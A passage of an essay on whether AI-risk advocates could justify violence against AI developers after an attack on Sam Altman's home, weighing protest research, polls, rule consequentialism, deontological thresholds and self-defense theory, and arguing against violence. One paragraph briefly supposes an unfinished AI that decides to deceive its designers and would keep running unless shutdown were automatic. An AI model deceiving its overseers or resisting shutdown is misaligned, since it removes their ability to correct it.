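Another reader was surprised that anyone could be so confident with such poor data. The commenter replied that 80% isn't very confident for a scientific question. The commenter reckoned that if you start at 50%, a study with perfect methods and a barely significant result (p = 0.049) should multiply your odds by about 5, which takes you to just over 80%. But no study in this field has perfect methods, and the commenter was unsure how much to discount for that.

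Another reader objected that experiments with news stories only show how people react to a group that the story describes as violent, while a successful violent group might frighten people into not calling it violent or into blaming its opponents for the disorder. Someone replied that Yudkowsky's claim was about whether violent groups achieve their goals, and gave Hamas as an example of one that hasn't.

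The first reader also suspected publication bias, saying that nobody wants to write a paper showing that violent protest works and no reviewer wants to approve one. Such a bias could badly distort the evidence. If ten studies found that violence helps and ten found that it hurts, but journals rejected half of the studies finding that it helps, the published studies would be 2-to-1 against violence.

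Some bias of this kind probably exists, but it can't be overwhelming. Gould and Klor published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, and Enos and colleagues in the *American Political Science Review*, both among the most prestigious journals in their fields. Editors like surprising results, and it is more surprising to find that terrorism works than that it fails.

It's harder to know how far any of this research applies to AI. The commenter thought research on protests was the better guide because the attack on Altman's home was much more like a protest than an uprising. That seems right, but the comparison is still loose because protests are public and usually involve crowds. Another advocate of reducing AI risk noted after the attack that Chenoweth studied movements for independence or a change of government, which are very different from a campaign for one policy. That advocate expected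 nonviolence to matter even more for AI.

None of these studies is about a race between companies and countries to build the same technology. Violence looks even less promising in such a race than in the cases researchers have studied, because other developers can replace any that are stopped and a ban would have to be worldwide. Historical averages are only a rough guide to an unprecedented situation, and a critic could say that this one might be an exception. But to justify condoning violence on that basis, the critic would need evidence that violence is more likely to work here than in the cases studied.

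### American opinion in 2026

Researchers could use the attack on Altman's home to study how violence affects opinion about AI, but we can't learn much from the available polls.

No major pollster seems to have asked Americans whether violence against AI companies is acceptable. The poll closest in time to the attack, YouGov's *Political Violence and Free Speech* (2026), was more general. It surveyed 1,115 American adults in late April, less than three weeks after the attack, and found that 5% thought politicians were sometimes justified in calling for violence against their political enemies, 84% thought they never were, and 11% weren't sure.

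Polls like this can easily mislead. Ohio State University's *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* describes a study in which an AI interviewer asked people to explain their answers. Many had taken "use of force" to mean something like legal action or removing a president. When researchers asked about recent violence in the United States, only around 3% supported it. Answers can also change with the news, as experts told PolitiFact, so a poll taken soon after an attack may partly measure reactions to it.

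Online reactions are an even worse guide. In *Online response to the attack on Sam Altman's house*, Roytburg (2026) reported a generational divide, but people who post about a firebombing aren't a representative sample of their generation.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026) compares a survey that ended in March with one from June and July. Opposition to new data centers in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%. Overall views of AI and support for regulating it hardly changed. Two attacks took place between the surveys: a shooting at the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data center and, four days later, the attack on Altman's home.

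These results conflict with the simple view that violence immediately turns the public against a cause, but they aren't evidence that violence helped. People had many other reasons to oppose data centers, including their electricity bills, and nobody knows what the figures would have been without the attacks. A survey of American adults also wouldn't measure the harms that doomers worry about most, such as companies becoming more secretive or foreign governments refusing to negotiate.

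The public was already sympathetic to much of what doomers want. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. A movement with that much public agreement has little need for the attention violence brings, and could lose a lot of support by resorting to it.

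## Following a rule instead of one's own calculation

A doomer who rejects violence only because the evidence is against it would have to reconsider whenever a new study came out. Someone who cares only about outcomes can avoid this by following a rule, a bit like deciding never to drive after drinking. A sensible person keeps to that rule even if they feel sober at the end of the evening, since alcohol also affects how sober they feel.

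This reply targets premise 4, that a rational person condones whatever has the best expected outcome. A person may want the best outcome and still refuse to judge each act of violence by their own estimate of its results.

### Corrupted hardware

Yudkowsky defended rules of this kind in an October 2008 essay, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. He argues that humans evolved to seize power while sincerely believing they were doing it for everyone's good. A revolutionary who thinks the tribe would be better off with him in charge can't easily check this, because the same brain produced both his ambition and his judgment. Yudkowsky calls this running on "corrupted hardware." His remedy is the seemingly paradoxical rule that people who want what is best for their tribe should "not murder even for the good of the tribe."

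Being convinced that one's situation is an exception to the rule against violence is poor evidence that it is. Suppose 10,000 people ask themselves whether violence would be right in their situation, and it would be for only one of them. If that person and 1% of the others become convinced that it would be right, then about 101 people are convinced and 100 of them are wrong. Someone who knows only that they are convinced should put the chance that they are right at about 1%.

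Someone who attacks an AI developer is more likely to get a prison sentence than power, but people enjoy revenge and the thought of being a hero, and both can distort their judgment. Yudkowsky's argument could therefore apply to such attacks even if he is mainly discussing acts that benefit the person who does them.

Six days later, in *Ethical Injunctions* (2008), Yudkowsky named these rules "ethical injunctions". They are rules against doing something even when it seems right, because it's more likely that you have made a mistake. He thinks they are needed not only because of corrupted hardware, but also because some kinds of act have a history of going disastrously wrong in ways nobody had thought of. He compares such acts to lottery tickets. Some tickets win, but nobody can justify buying one on the grounds that it will. Similarly, an injunction against violence can make sense even if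 violence would be right in some rare cases, provided that people can't reliably recognize those cases.

Yudkowsky argues that bias can distort even a calculation that tries to allow for bias and unforeseen disasters, so a result that still favors violence may itself be a product of bias. He imagines an unfinished AI whose designers want it to shut down if it ever decides to deceive them. The shutdown has to be automatic, because if the AI could first recalculate whether shutting down was a good idea, the fault that made it want to deceive them would probably also make it keep running. He also observes that people who think they are smarter than their ethics always want looser rules. If they were correcting mistakes in the old rules, we would expect some of the corrections to make the rules stricter.

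Yudkowsky isn't sure that any injunction should hold in every conceivable situation. His hardest example is a civilian ferry that Norwegian saboteurs sank during the Second World War because it was carrying heavy water for Germany's nuclear program. A watchman had let them stay on board after they told him they were escaping the Gestapo, and they didn't warn him. Eighteen people died. Yudkowsky thinks Germany very likely wouldn't have built a bomb anyway, but he can't bring himself to condemn the sinking.

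A critic could fairly ask why anyone who accepts eighteen deaths to prevent a bomb that probably would not have been built would accept none to prevent extinction. Part of the answer is that the saboteurs were working for Allied governments in a war, so they weren't relying only on their own judgment. But the example shows that Yudkowsky's injunctions allow exceptions, so they can't prove that violence is never right.

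### The unilateralist's curse

Even unbiased people have a reason to distrust their own judgment here. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe a problem that arises when any one of several people can do something that affects everyone.

Suppose 20 people are each considering the same harmful act, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. The chance that all 20 judge correctly is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. So there is about a 64% chance that at least one of them goes ahead. In general, if each of N people has a probability p of making the mistake, the chance that at least one does is:

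1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With 100 people instead of 20, it is over 99%.

The problem in this example is that the most optimistic person decides for everyone, however sensible the group is on average. It arises even though nobody is selfish or unusually careless. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to an auction, where the winner often overpays because the highest bid tends to come from whoever overestimated the item's value most.

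The calculation assumes that people make mistakes independently. If all 20 had taken their opinions from the same essay, they would tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance of at least one mistake would be closer to 5%. Real doomers' mistakes are probably partly independent, but there are far more than 20 doomers.

To counter the curse, the paper proposes a principle of conformity. When acting for the common good in such a situation, you should "reduce your likelihood of unilaterally undertaking or spoiling the initiative" to a level expected in advance to lift the curse. To limit the whole group's chance of a mistake to 5%, each of the 20 people in the example would have to reduce their own chance to about 0.26%.

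They could do this by sharing their evidence before anyone acts. They could also keep their own opinions but leave the decision to the law or a majority vote, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought." If they can't communicate, each can ask what it would mean to be the only person in favor.

Suppose a doomer is undecided about whether an attack would help, then concludes that it would, and judgments like this are right 95% of the time. If one equally reliable person independently reaches the opposite conclusion, the chance that the attack would help falls to 50%. If two do, it falls to 5%. Many people share this doomer's fear of AI and want the same outcome, and the leading figures among them reject violence. Some of them are surely copying one another, but two independent judgments are enough to reverse the conclusion.

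Some historical cases count against the principle of conformity. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that mavericks have often been right, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds others, including Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman, and argues that society already punishes dissent so heavily that pushing people further toward conformity would do more harm than good.

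That may well be right about new ideas, but it gives little support to the argument for condoning violence. The post doesn't praise any of these people for attacking someone, and it accepts that some areas, such as sharing weapons technology, need particular caution. A commenter on the post suggests a sensible compromise, which is to think unilaterally and act multilaterally.

The unilateralist's curse also applies to AI developers. If several companies could each build superintelligence, the one that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to go ahead. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that institutions usually keep the curse under control, but that it remains serious for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three categories. A doomer can therefore use the same argument against a company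 that risks everyone's lives and against a person who attacks the company, though the law already restrains the attacker much more than the company.

### Two levels of moral thinking

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), R. M. Hare set out a general theory of when to calculate and when to follow rules, based on two levels of thought. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles they have learned, such as not lying or hurting others. At the critical level, they work out what would have the best results and use this to choose the principles they follow the rest of the time.

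Hare imagined an "archangel" with superhuman knowledge and no bias, who could think critically about everything, and a "prole" who could only follow intuitions. Real people are a bit of both, and they need critical thinking when their principles conflict or a case is very unusual.

An unusual case calls for critical thinking only from someone who can do it well. Human extinction is about as unusual as a case can be, as a critic will point out, but a person who is frightened, angry and convinced that time is running out probably can't think critically well. The same person could have done that thinking on a calmer day, and might have chosen a principle for exactly this situation, such as never to use private violence, least of all when everything seems to depend on it.

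Hooker (2020) explains in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* why nearly all consequentialists agree that people shouldn't make everyday moral decisions by calculating expected value. People often don't know all their options, or how likely each result is, and the effort of finding out can outweigh the benefit. They underestimate harms to others when they themselves stand to gain. And if we knew that other people would hurt us whenever they convinced themselves it was for the best, we would have to spend much of our time and money protecting ourselves.

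Hooker compares two ways of making decisions, each of which leads to 1,000 acts. One produces 990 acts that are the best available and 10 disasters, while the other produces 1,000 acts that are all slightly worse than the best. If each best act is worth 10, each slightly worse one 9 and each disaster −1,000, the first method totals −100 and the second 9,000. A rule against private violence could similarly be worth having even if it sometimes ruled out the best act.

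According to rule consequentialism, the theory Hooker developed in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), an act is wrong if it's forbidden by the code of rules whose widespread acceptance would have the greatest expected value. Accepting a rule here means being motivated by it, not just knowing it. Hooker can therefore call an act of violence wrong even if it actually had the best results, as long as the best code forbids it. Hare would have to call that act right, even though a person with good principles wouldn't have done it.

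### A rule that everyone may use

Because Hooker's code is for everyone, we can't choose its rules by imagining that only sensible people will use them. Suppose a rule allowed anyone to use violence if they believed the stakes were extreme enough. A doomer could use this rule, but so could someone who thinks that delaying AI causes deaths. About 60 million people die each year. Someone who believed that superintelligence would prevent half of these deaths could attribute 30 million deaths to each year of delay, and the rule would let them attack doomers.

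If the critic restricted the rule to preventing extinction, people who think humanity will need advanced AI to survive future wars or pandemics could still use it. Restricting it to people who are right about extinction wouldn't help, because everyone who used it would believe they were right.

Someone who judges each act by its results can object that a single attack won't make everyone adopt the rule. This is a weakness in the universal test, especially if the attacker's motive stays secret. But condoning violence is more like setting a standard than carrying out one attack. A doomer could say without contradiction that they condone violence only by people who are right about the risk. Their opponents could say the same, though, and nobody would be safer than under the broader rule.

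In 2023, a member of an online forum where people often discuss AI risk asked why violence against AI labs was taboo if it seemed to follow from doomers' views. Most who replied defended the taboo. One wrote that almost everyone who claims to be an exception is mistaken and ends up doing harm. Another called such taboos guardrails and said that people are rarely clever enough to predict the effects of removing one. This commenter thought that environmentalists had made climate change worse by opposing nuclear power, and that doomers shouldn't assume they understand their own cause any better.

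Others were more worried about how opponents would respond. One commenter warned that if you advocate violence against people you strongly disagree with, you signal that they may do the same to you, and they may be better at it. Another imagined a conflict like the Troubles in Northern Ireland, in which each side would build AI as a weapon and put little effort into making it safe, because doing so would mean falling behind.

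The questioner wasn't satisfied and asked what would justify violence if preventing extinction doesn't. They also argued that because morality comes from humanity, it makes no sense to let a moral rule stand in the way of humanity's survival. But the people an attack would hurt are part of humanity too, and a rule that stops people from attacking one another over their predictions may well help humanity survive.

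The same person made a better point by asking about those who resisted the Nazis. Hardly anyone would want a rule that condemned them. This suggests that the best rule against private violence has exceptions, perhaps for people living under a murderous government they can't oppose through courts or elections. Such an exception wouldn't cover a doomer in a democracy, who is free to campaign for a ban on superintelligence.

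One commenter thought doomers were choosing between a bad situation and one that violence has made worse. The commenter thought the question rested on a fantasy of choosing between accepting their fate and struggling gloriously against it. Yudkowsky's argument about corrupted hardware helps explain why this fantasy is tempting.

### Rule worship

Smart (1956), in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, made the best-known objection to theories like Hooker's. He argued that if we know breaking a rule would do more good than keeping it, and we have complete faith in the impartiality of our calculations, it seems perverse to keep the rule. He later suggested in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams 1973) that some conflicts between moral rules and human welfare come from "superstitious 'rule worship'."

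The history of the idea supports his worry. George Berkeley, the Irish philosopher and bishop, wrote in 1712 that moral rules aim at the good of mankind but that "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes this as an early statement of rule consequentialism. Berkeley was arguing that subjects must never rebel against their lawful ruler, even a tyrant. Most people today would say Berkeley carried his rule too far.

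Yudkowsky and Hare have a good answer to Smart, which is that people considering violence should never fully trust their own impartiality. Following a rule because you know your judgment is unreliable is not superstitious. Smart accepted much of this and recommended rules of thumb for people who are short of time or likely to be biased. He would still want them to drop the rule once they knew that breaking it would do more good. In practice, though, someone who thinks the world is about to end is the kind of person who needs such a rule.

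Hooker can't give this answer, because he thinks it can be wrong to break a rule even if the calculation is correct. He says people can accept rule consequentialism because it fits their moral convictions better than other theories do, without being committed above all to producing the most good. This seems to answer the charge that the theory is incoherent. But a person who cares *only* about outcomes can't fully accept it without caring about something else as well, though they can still follow Hare.

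A related worry is that if we add an exception wherever breaking a rule would do more good, we end up judging each act by its results again. Card (2007), in *Inconsistency and the Theoretical Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism*, discusses the resulting dilemma, in which rule consequentialism either collapses into the theory it was meant to replace or is inconsistent. Hooker responds by counting the harm that the exceptions themselves do. Complicated rules are hard to teach and remember, and people can't trust one another if everyone has a long list of excuses for breaking them.

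### Hooker's exception for disasters

Hooker's code has one very large exception, a rule to prevent disasters that overrides the other rules when they conflict with it. Without this rule, the code might require people to keep a minor promise even if someone would die as a result.

The exception seems to restore the condoning argument. *Reasons for Rule Consequentialists* (Woodard 2022) quotes Hooker's view that a small disaster is enough to justify breaking a small promise, but that it takes "a much larger disaster" to justify seriously injuring innocent people. Human extinction is surely large enough. It isn't a borderline case of the kind discussed in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions* (Woollard 2022), which argues that there will sometimes be no definite answer to whether an outcome is bad enough for the exception to apply, and that this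 vagueness counts in the theory's favor.

Doomers can reply that the exception applies only when breaking a rule is necessary to prevent the disaster. Hooker would let you lie to prevent a disaster if lying were the only way. By the same standard, an attack on an AI developer would qualify only if it would prevent extinction and no lawful action could. Someone who thinks an attack would leave the risk unchanged or raise it can't use the exception, however high their P(doom).

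This reply is correct, but it makes the rule depend on premise 3 again. If doomers became convinced that only violence would work, the exception would permit it.

A better reply is that the exception is also part of a code for everyone, so we have to consider what would happen if everyone accepted it. Suppose you break down a neighbor's door to rescue a child from a fire. Other people can see the fire, breaking in obviously helps, and if you were mistaken, you could pay for a new door. An exception for cases like this does a lot of good and very little harm. But an exception for killing to prevent disasters that are years away, and whose probability experts dispute, would license violence by both sides of the argument about AI. The best code would therefore probably have a broad exception for breaking down doors and breaking promises, and a very narrow one for private violence.

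Hooker's own scale, on which worse acts need larger disasters to justify them, partly supports this reply. But the scale concerns how bad the disaster is, and the reply also needs a requirement about how obvious the disaster is.

A narrow exception might one day forbid the act that would have saved everyone, as the critic could answer, and the loss would be enormous. But a broad exception could also lead to extinction, if the violence it encouraged destroyed the cooperation needed for a treaty. It would also probably allow violence by many more people who are wrong about it than people who are right.

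### If the agent's judgment were reliable

The argument from corrupted hardware doesn't apply to someone whose judgment is reliable, and Yudkowsky accepts this. Philosophers often ask whether it would be right to push one person in front of a train to save five others. Yudkowsky says that he doesn't push people in front of trains, because he is human. But he wouldn't be alarmed if a well-designed AI, with accurate estimates and no tendency to be corrupted by power, decided to push the person when there was truly no alternative. The unilateralist's curse would also disappear in a group whose members never made mistakes.

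Some reasons for following rules would still apply to someone with reliable judgment. Other people can't see whether that person's judgment is reliable, and many unreliable people would claim the same exemption from the rules. A reliable person who wanted to preserve trust would have to consider how their example might affect these people.

Another reason, from LessWrong's *Ethical Injunction*, is that some opportunities to break a rule exist only because people trust others to keep it. Someone planning a murder will confess to a priest only if he expects the priest to keep it secret. If priests were known to make an exception for murder, people planning murders would stop confessing, and priests would have nothing to report. Similarly, officials and AI researchers meet and listen to doomers partly because they don't expect to be attacked. If doomers were known to make an exception to nonviolence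 when the stakes are extreme, many of these conversations would end, even if the doomers judged every case correctly.

But trust suffers only if people find out. Suppose someone with perfect judgment knew that an attack would prevent extinction, that nothing else would, and that nobody would ever discover or copy it. If they cared only about outcomes, they would have to consider the attack acceptable. Hooker's exception for disasters would probably permit it too. No real doomer knows anything like this, so the case gives them no reason to condone actual violence. Anyone who thinks the attack would still be wrong must believe that some prohibitions don't depend on results.

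## Moral limits on harming others when the stakes are extreme

Most people accept at least one prohibition that doesn't depend on results. Suppose a surgeon has five patients who will die without new organs, and a healthy visitor whose organs would save all five. Killing the visitor would leave four more people alive, yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* reports that everyone condemns it.

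Moral constraints can forbid a killing even when it would prevent other killings. According to Rawling's *Deontology*, deontologists think you may not intentionally kill an innocent person even to stop others from killing many more, while consequentialists think you may be required to.

If such constraints exist, premise 4 is false, because an act can have the best expected outcome and still be unacceptable. A doomer who accepts these constraints can condemn an attack on an AI developer without predicting its effects. Zvi holds this position and allows "No exceptions" apart from the force a state needs to enforce its laws.

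Constraints face what philosophers call the paradox of deontology. If killing is so bad, it seems we should want as few killings as possible, even if that means committing one. The usual reply is that the surgeon has a duty to the visitor, not a duty to minimize killings. Similarly, if breaking a promise to a friend would get two strangers to keep theirs, you would still owe it to your friend to keep yours. This reply makes constraints coherent, but it doesn't explain why we should accept them.

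### What makes an attack wrong

In *Only law can prevent extinction*, Yudkowsky chose not to rely on morality. He wrote that some readers would not be convinced by hearing that doomers may simply be good people, but that the answer that violence would fail works for everyone.

A commenter under the essay found this unsatisfying. When people asked Yudkowsky whether terrorism would be worth it if it could stop AI, he replied that he hadn't said so and linked to his essay on corrupted hardware. Other advocates of AI safety said that attacking Altman was evil for the usual reasons, but that this wouldn't persuade anyone who was considering violence. The commenter thought listeners get nervous when someone argues at length that terrorism wouldn't work instead of just saying it's wrong. Someone who needs a clever argument to conclude that terrorism is wrong might find another clever argument for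 a different conclusion.

The commenter suggested that the reasons for ordinary morality still apply in extreme situations, since people most need to trust one another when the world might be ending. But the commenter wasn't confident this was true and wanted someone to write out the full argument.

One explanation of why it can be wrong to harm one person to save others is that people have a right not to be killed or injured, which nobody else may trade away for a benefit to others. Some philosophers base this on a right not to be used as a means without one's consent. A surgeon who kills a visitor and transplants his organs to save five patients violates that right, because the surgeon needs the visitor's body to save them. A bystander who diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a track where it will kill one doesn't use the person who dies, since the five would survive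 even if the second track were empty. Most people think diverting the trolley is permissible.

An attacker might want to remove someone who contributes to the danger, or to frighten others who do. If others would take over the victim's work, as Yudkowsky argues, removing one person achieves very little, and the attack could have a large effect only through fear. An attacker who relies on fear uses the victim's suffering to influence other people, which is uncomfortably close to what the surgeon does. So the more replaceable developers are, the more an attack would have to depend on this kind of harm, which is especially hard to justify.

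Scott Alexander starts from social norms in *What Deontological Bars?* (2026). He thinks the rule against assassination binds even someone who correctly foresees that killing a bad leader would bring a better one to power, because many others would wrongly claim the same foresight.

Alexander has trouble turning this into a precise rule. "Act as if everyone would do the same" seems to require Ukraine to disband its army. "Don't be the first to break a norm that generally works" avoids that problem, but some people will always be eager to declare a norm broken. He doesn't think recent attempts on Donald Trump's life license retaliation, for example. He settles on a rough rule that people shouldn't do what would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm has broken down so badly that their enemies would exploit them for following it. He admits that this still takes judgment, but it clearly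 rules out firebombing an executive's home in a country where most political opponents don't attack each other.

Alexander's explanation is close to the commenter's, but it leaves out the wrong done to the victim. Someone recovering from burns would say that the attacker wronged *them*, not just that he weakened a useful norm. The rights-based explanation accounts for this, and a doomer can accept both explanations.

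### Though the world perish

Absolutists think some constraints hold whatever the consequences. Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish." Elizabeth Anscombe held that a truly moral person wouldn't even consider breaking such a constraint to avert a disaster. Bernard Williams thought the most horrifying situations lie beyond morality, and that people facing them just act.

An absolutist doomer, who holds that killing an innocent person is always wrong, has a complete answer to the condoning argument. But that answer is hard to accept, because doomers think everyone could literally die. The absolutist would have to let that happen rather than kill one innocent person, even if they were certain that the killing would prevent it and that nothing else would.

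Absolutism also has trouble with uncertainty, as Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued in a 2006 article. Suppose the rule forbids any act with more than a 1% chance of killing an innocent person. If two acts each carry a separate 0.6% chance, doing both carries about a 1.2% chance, so the rule seems to forbid doing both even though it permits each one.

Many deontologists therefore accept a threshold. They hold that you may not kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but that you may, and perhaps must, once the number you could save is large enough. The legal philosopher Michael Moore defended this view in a 1989 article on torture, and Larry Alexander, also a legal philosopher, summarizes it in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000).

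Larry Alexander objects that any particular threshold is arbitrary. If it is 1,000 lives, why not 900 or 2,000? He also shows that thresholds have strange results. Suppose killing one innocent person would save 999 people in danger. With a threshold of 1,000, you have to let the 999 die. But if you pushed one more person into danger, you could then kill the innocent person and save all 1,000, including the person you pushed.

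A sliding threshold, which is higher for worse acts, fits common sense better but raises another problem. Suppose we count killing someone as 1,000 times as bad as letting someone die, then do whatever has the best total. We would kill one person to save 1,001 but not to save 999. A threshold deontologist would do the same, so it's unclear whether the view is still an alternative to consequentialism. *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) replies that whether thresholds are alien to deontology depends on a more basic question about how the theory works.

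These are serious objections to any exact number. But many useful distinctions have no exact boundary, and the location of this one hardly matters here, because eight billion deaths is eight million times a threshold of 1,000. A threshold deontologist who refused to count human extinction as bad enough would have to explain what the threshold was for, which seems to support the critic's argument.

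### What a threshold requires

Like Hooker's exception for disasters, a threshold applies only if breaking the rule would prevent the disaster, so the critic must show more than that the disaster would be enormous. In the standard example, a hidden nuclear device will kill a million people unless someone tortures a captive into revealing its location. The million lives count toward the threshold only if the torture is necessary and would probably work. They don't count if the captive doesn't know where the device is or the police have already found it, because torturing him would then save nobody.

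Defenders of thresholds have a good reason to insist that the harm be *likely* to work, even if they can't say exactly how likely. A critic might object that an attack with even a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction would save 8,000 lives in expectation, far more than 1,000. But suppose killing the visitor gave the surgeon a one-in-a-million chance of discovering a cure that would save all of humanity. That would also save 8,000 lives in expectation, and hardly anyone who believes in constraints would allow it. Almost any harmful act has some tiny chance of preventing something terrible, so if tiny chances were enough, constraints would almost never apply.

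There is also some dispute about how to reason once a case passes the threshold. If ordinary consequentialism applies, violence must have better consequences than every alternative, including lawful campaigning. So Moore's view supports the critic only if violence would probably prevent extinction and nothing less harmful would.

### The argument from self-defense

A critic can avoid arguing about constraints on harming innocent people by denying that AI developers are innocent. Almost everyone except strict pacifists thinks you may kill someone who is trying to murder you if you have no other way to survive. The critic argues that the people building superintelligence will kill everyone if they continue, so stopping them by force is self-defense. A poster quoted by Zvi wrote that hurting an AI executive is "completely insane" or "totally sensible" depending on whether you really think he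 is going to kill children.

This is probably the best version of the condoning argument, because it doesn't need premise 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) points out that killing a murderer to save one victim doesn't save more lives overall. It is permissible because the murderer is *liable* to defensive harm, meaning he has no right against it in the circumstances. He can't complain about it, claim compensation or fight back. The person on the trolley's second track keeps all his rights, even if diverting the trolley is justified.

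So the critic first has to show that AI developers are liable. The attack would also have to be necessary and proportionate, with a reasonable prospect of success. The law usually adds that the threat must be imminent.

### Developers who act in good faith

Philosophers disagree about what makes someone liable, and a case in Jeff McMahan's 2005 article "The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing" divides them. A careful driver with a well-maintained car loses control through no fault of her own and will kill a pedestrian unless he blows up the car with her inside.

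McMahan thinks the driver is liable. She chose to do something she knew was slightly risky, so it's fairer for the harm to fall on her than on the pedestrian. Kimberly Ferzan thinks a person is liable only if they are to blame for the threat, and the driver isn't. Jonathan Quong, who wrote *The Morality of Defensive Force* (2020), also says she isn't liable, because careful driving is a justified practice and so she doesn't treat the pedestrian as though he lacked a right he has. On Judith Jarvis Thomson's view, even someone the wind blows down a well is liable if she will crush the person at the bottom.

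The table applies these views to a developer who reasonably believes that their AI is safe, but whose AI really would kill people.

| View | What makes a person liable | Careful driver | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferzan | Being to blame for the threat | Not liable | Not liable |
| McMahan | Being morally responsible for the threat, even without blame | Liable | Probably liable |
| Quong | Treating others as if they lacked rights they have | Not liable | Probably not liable |
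| Thomson | Being about to violate someone's right, even innocently | Liable | Liable |

Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, calls people like this developer "minimally responsible" threateners. Some philosophers find it hard to believe that a person could lose the right to life just through a reasonable choice and terrible luck.

Many AI developers admit that their work is dangerous, which makes them less like the driver. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that designers who go ahead despite a grave risk should bear greater responsibility, and that being unable to predict what an AI will do does not excuse them. This seems right, but it concerns legal responsibility, and courts may be right to punish someone even if no private person may attack them.

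Other developers think that somebody will build superintelligence anyway, and that the world will be safer if cautious people build it first. They might accept that everyone has a right not to be endangered and still see their work as the lesser evil. On Quong's account, such a person isn't liable even if the reasoning is mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that David Clark treats this as an objection to the account, since such a mistake can get people killed.

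The LessWrong post *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs* argues that working for a dangerous company breaks a moral rule only if the worker believes the company is dangerous. If they don't, the post recommends telling them they are wrong about the danger instead of accusing them of breaking the rule. That is good advice about blame, but it can't settle whether developers are liable, because McMahan considers his driver liable even though she also believes she is safe.

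The bigger problem for the critic is that these views apply most clearly to people who actually pose a threat. The driver becomes liable when her car goes out of control, not when she starts the engine. Suppose there is a 50% chance that some company's AI will kill everyone, and 20 companies are equally likely to build it. Each company then has a 2.5% chance of building that AI, so anyone who attacked one company's staff would have a 97.5% chance of attacking people whose AI was never going to cause the catastrophe.

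The critic could reply that companies learn from each other, so all of them contribute to the threat. In a case from the encyclopedia, a man holds his victim down in a bathtub while 110 helpers each pour in a liter of water. It takes 100 liters to drown the victim. Intuitively, the victim may kill a helper if this is necessary to escape, although no single helper's water makes a difference. But the helpers are being paid to help with a murder, and most AI developers don't think they are doing anything like that. Stopping one helper would also still leave 109 liters, enough to drown the victim, so killing a helper is useful only if it lets the victim escape some other way.

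Even if all the companies contribute, someone with a P(doom) of 50% thinks there is an even chance that none of them will cause a catastrophe. In another of McMahan's cases, a homeowner sees on the news that a murderer has escaped, and then the murderer's innocent twin rings her doorbell. She reasonably mistakes him for his brother and takes aim. McMahan thinks she is liable to defensive harm because she is responsible for threatening an innocent man. A doomer who attacked a developer and turned out to be wrong about the danger would be in her position.

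### Necessity, success and imminence

Even if a particular developer were liable, violence would still have to be necessary. A defender must compare the available ways of averting the threat and choose the one that does the least harm, giving less weight to harm that falls on a liable person. The chances of success also matter. Killing an attacker may count as necessary if it has a 90% chance of saving the victim and breaking his arm has only a 10% chance, but it may not if breaking his arm has a 70% chance.

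This comparison is hard only when the more harmful option is also more likely to work. If doomers are right that violence would damage the campaign for a treaty, then violence is both more harmful and less likely to work than campaigning alone.

An attack that can't avert a threat may also wrong its victim. Imagine someone has given you a fatal dose of poison and there is no antidote. McMahan thinks people can be liable only to necessary harm, so the poisoner isn't liable to be killed. Helen Frowe, in *Defensive Killing* (2014), allows that people can be liable to some unnecessary harm, but only if it would at least help avert the threat. She therefore agrees that the poisoner isn't liable, and on both views killing the poisoner would violate the poisoner's rights.

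This partly answers the complaint under Yudkowsky's essay. If people have a right against useless harm, the fact that an attack would not work helps explain why it is wrong. But that can't explain why a successful attack would be wrong.

Some people think useless resistance can be justified. In another case from the encyclopedia, gunmen have surrounded a man and will kill him whatever he does. Many people think he may still shoot one or two of them, and Daniel Statman argues that he would be defending his honor. A doomer who had given up hope couldn't use this argument to justify attacking an AI developer. The gunmen are plainly trying to murder the man, and shooting at them doesn't put anyone else's survival at risk. An attack on an AI developer could reduce everyone's chance of survival, and one person's honor can't justify that.

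The law's requirement of imminence is more controversial. Some philosophers see it as a rough test of necessity, because people can usually deal with a distant threat in some other way. If a kidnapper plans to kill his prisoner in a week, and today is the prisoner's only chance to escape by force, it would be absurd to make the prisoner wait. But Ferzan argued in a 2004 article that imminence matters in its own right, because self-defense is a response to aggression, and a person who has only planned an attack hasn't attacked anyone yet.

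The critic has a problem on either view. The kidnapper's prisoner has no legal or political way to get help, while someone in a democracy who fears AI catastrophe can campaign, sue and lobby. Nobody has yet built the superintelligence they fear, either. If it were days away and no government would act, the objection that the threat isn't imminent would be much weaker. Even then, the attack would have to work, and the attacker would need good evidence that it would.

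### Family, guards and everyone else

Proportionality compares the harm a defender does with the harm they prevent. It would be disproportionate to kill someone to avoid a slap. Killing a person who really was about to exterminate humanity would obviously pass this test.

But a fire at someone's home also endangers other people. A partner, child or neighbor doesn't become liable to be harmed by being nearby, and neither does a guard by protecting the house. One of the two attempted murder charges after the attack on Altman's home concerns a security guard. In *The Limits of Self-Defense*, McMahan says a victim ought to break the arm of the person threatening them rather than save themselves by doing a lesser harm to an innocent bystander.

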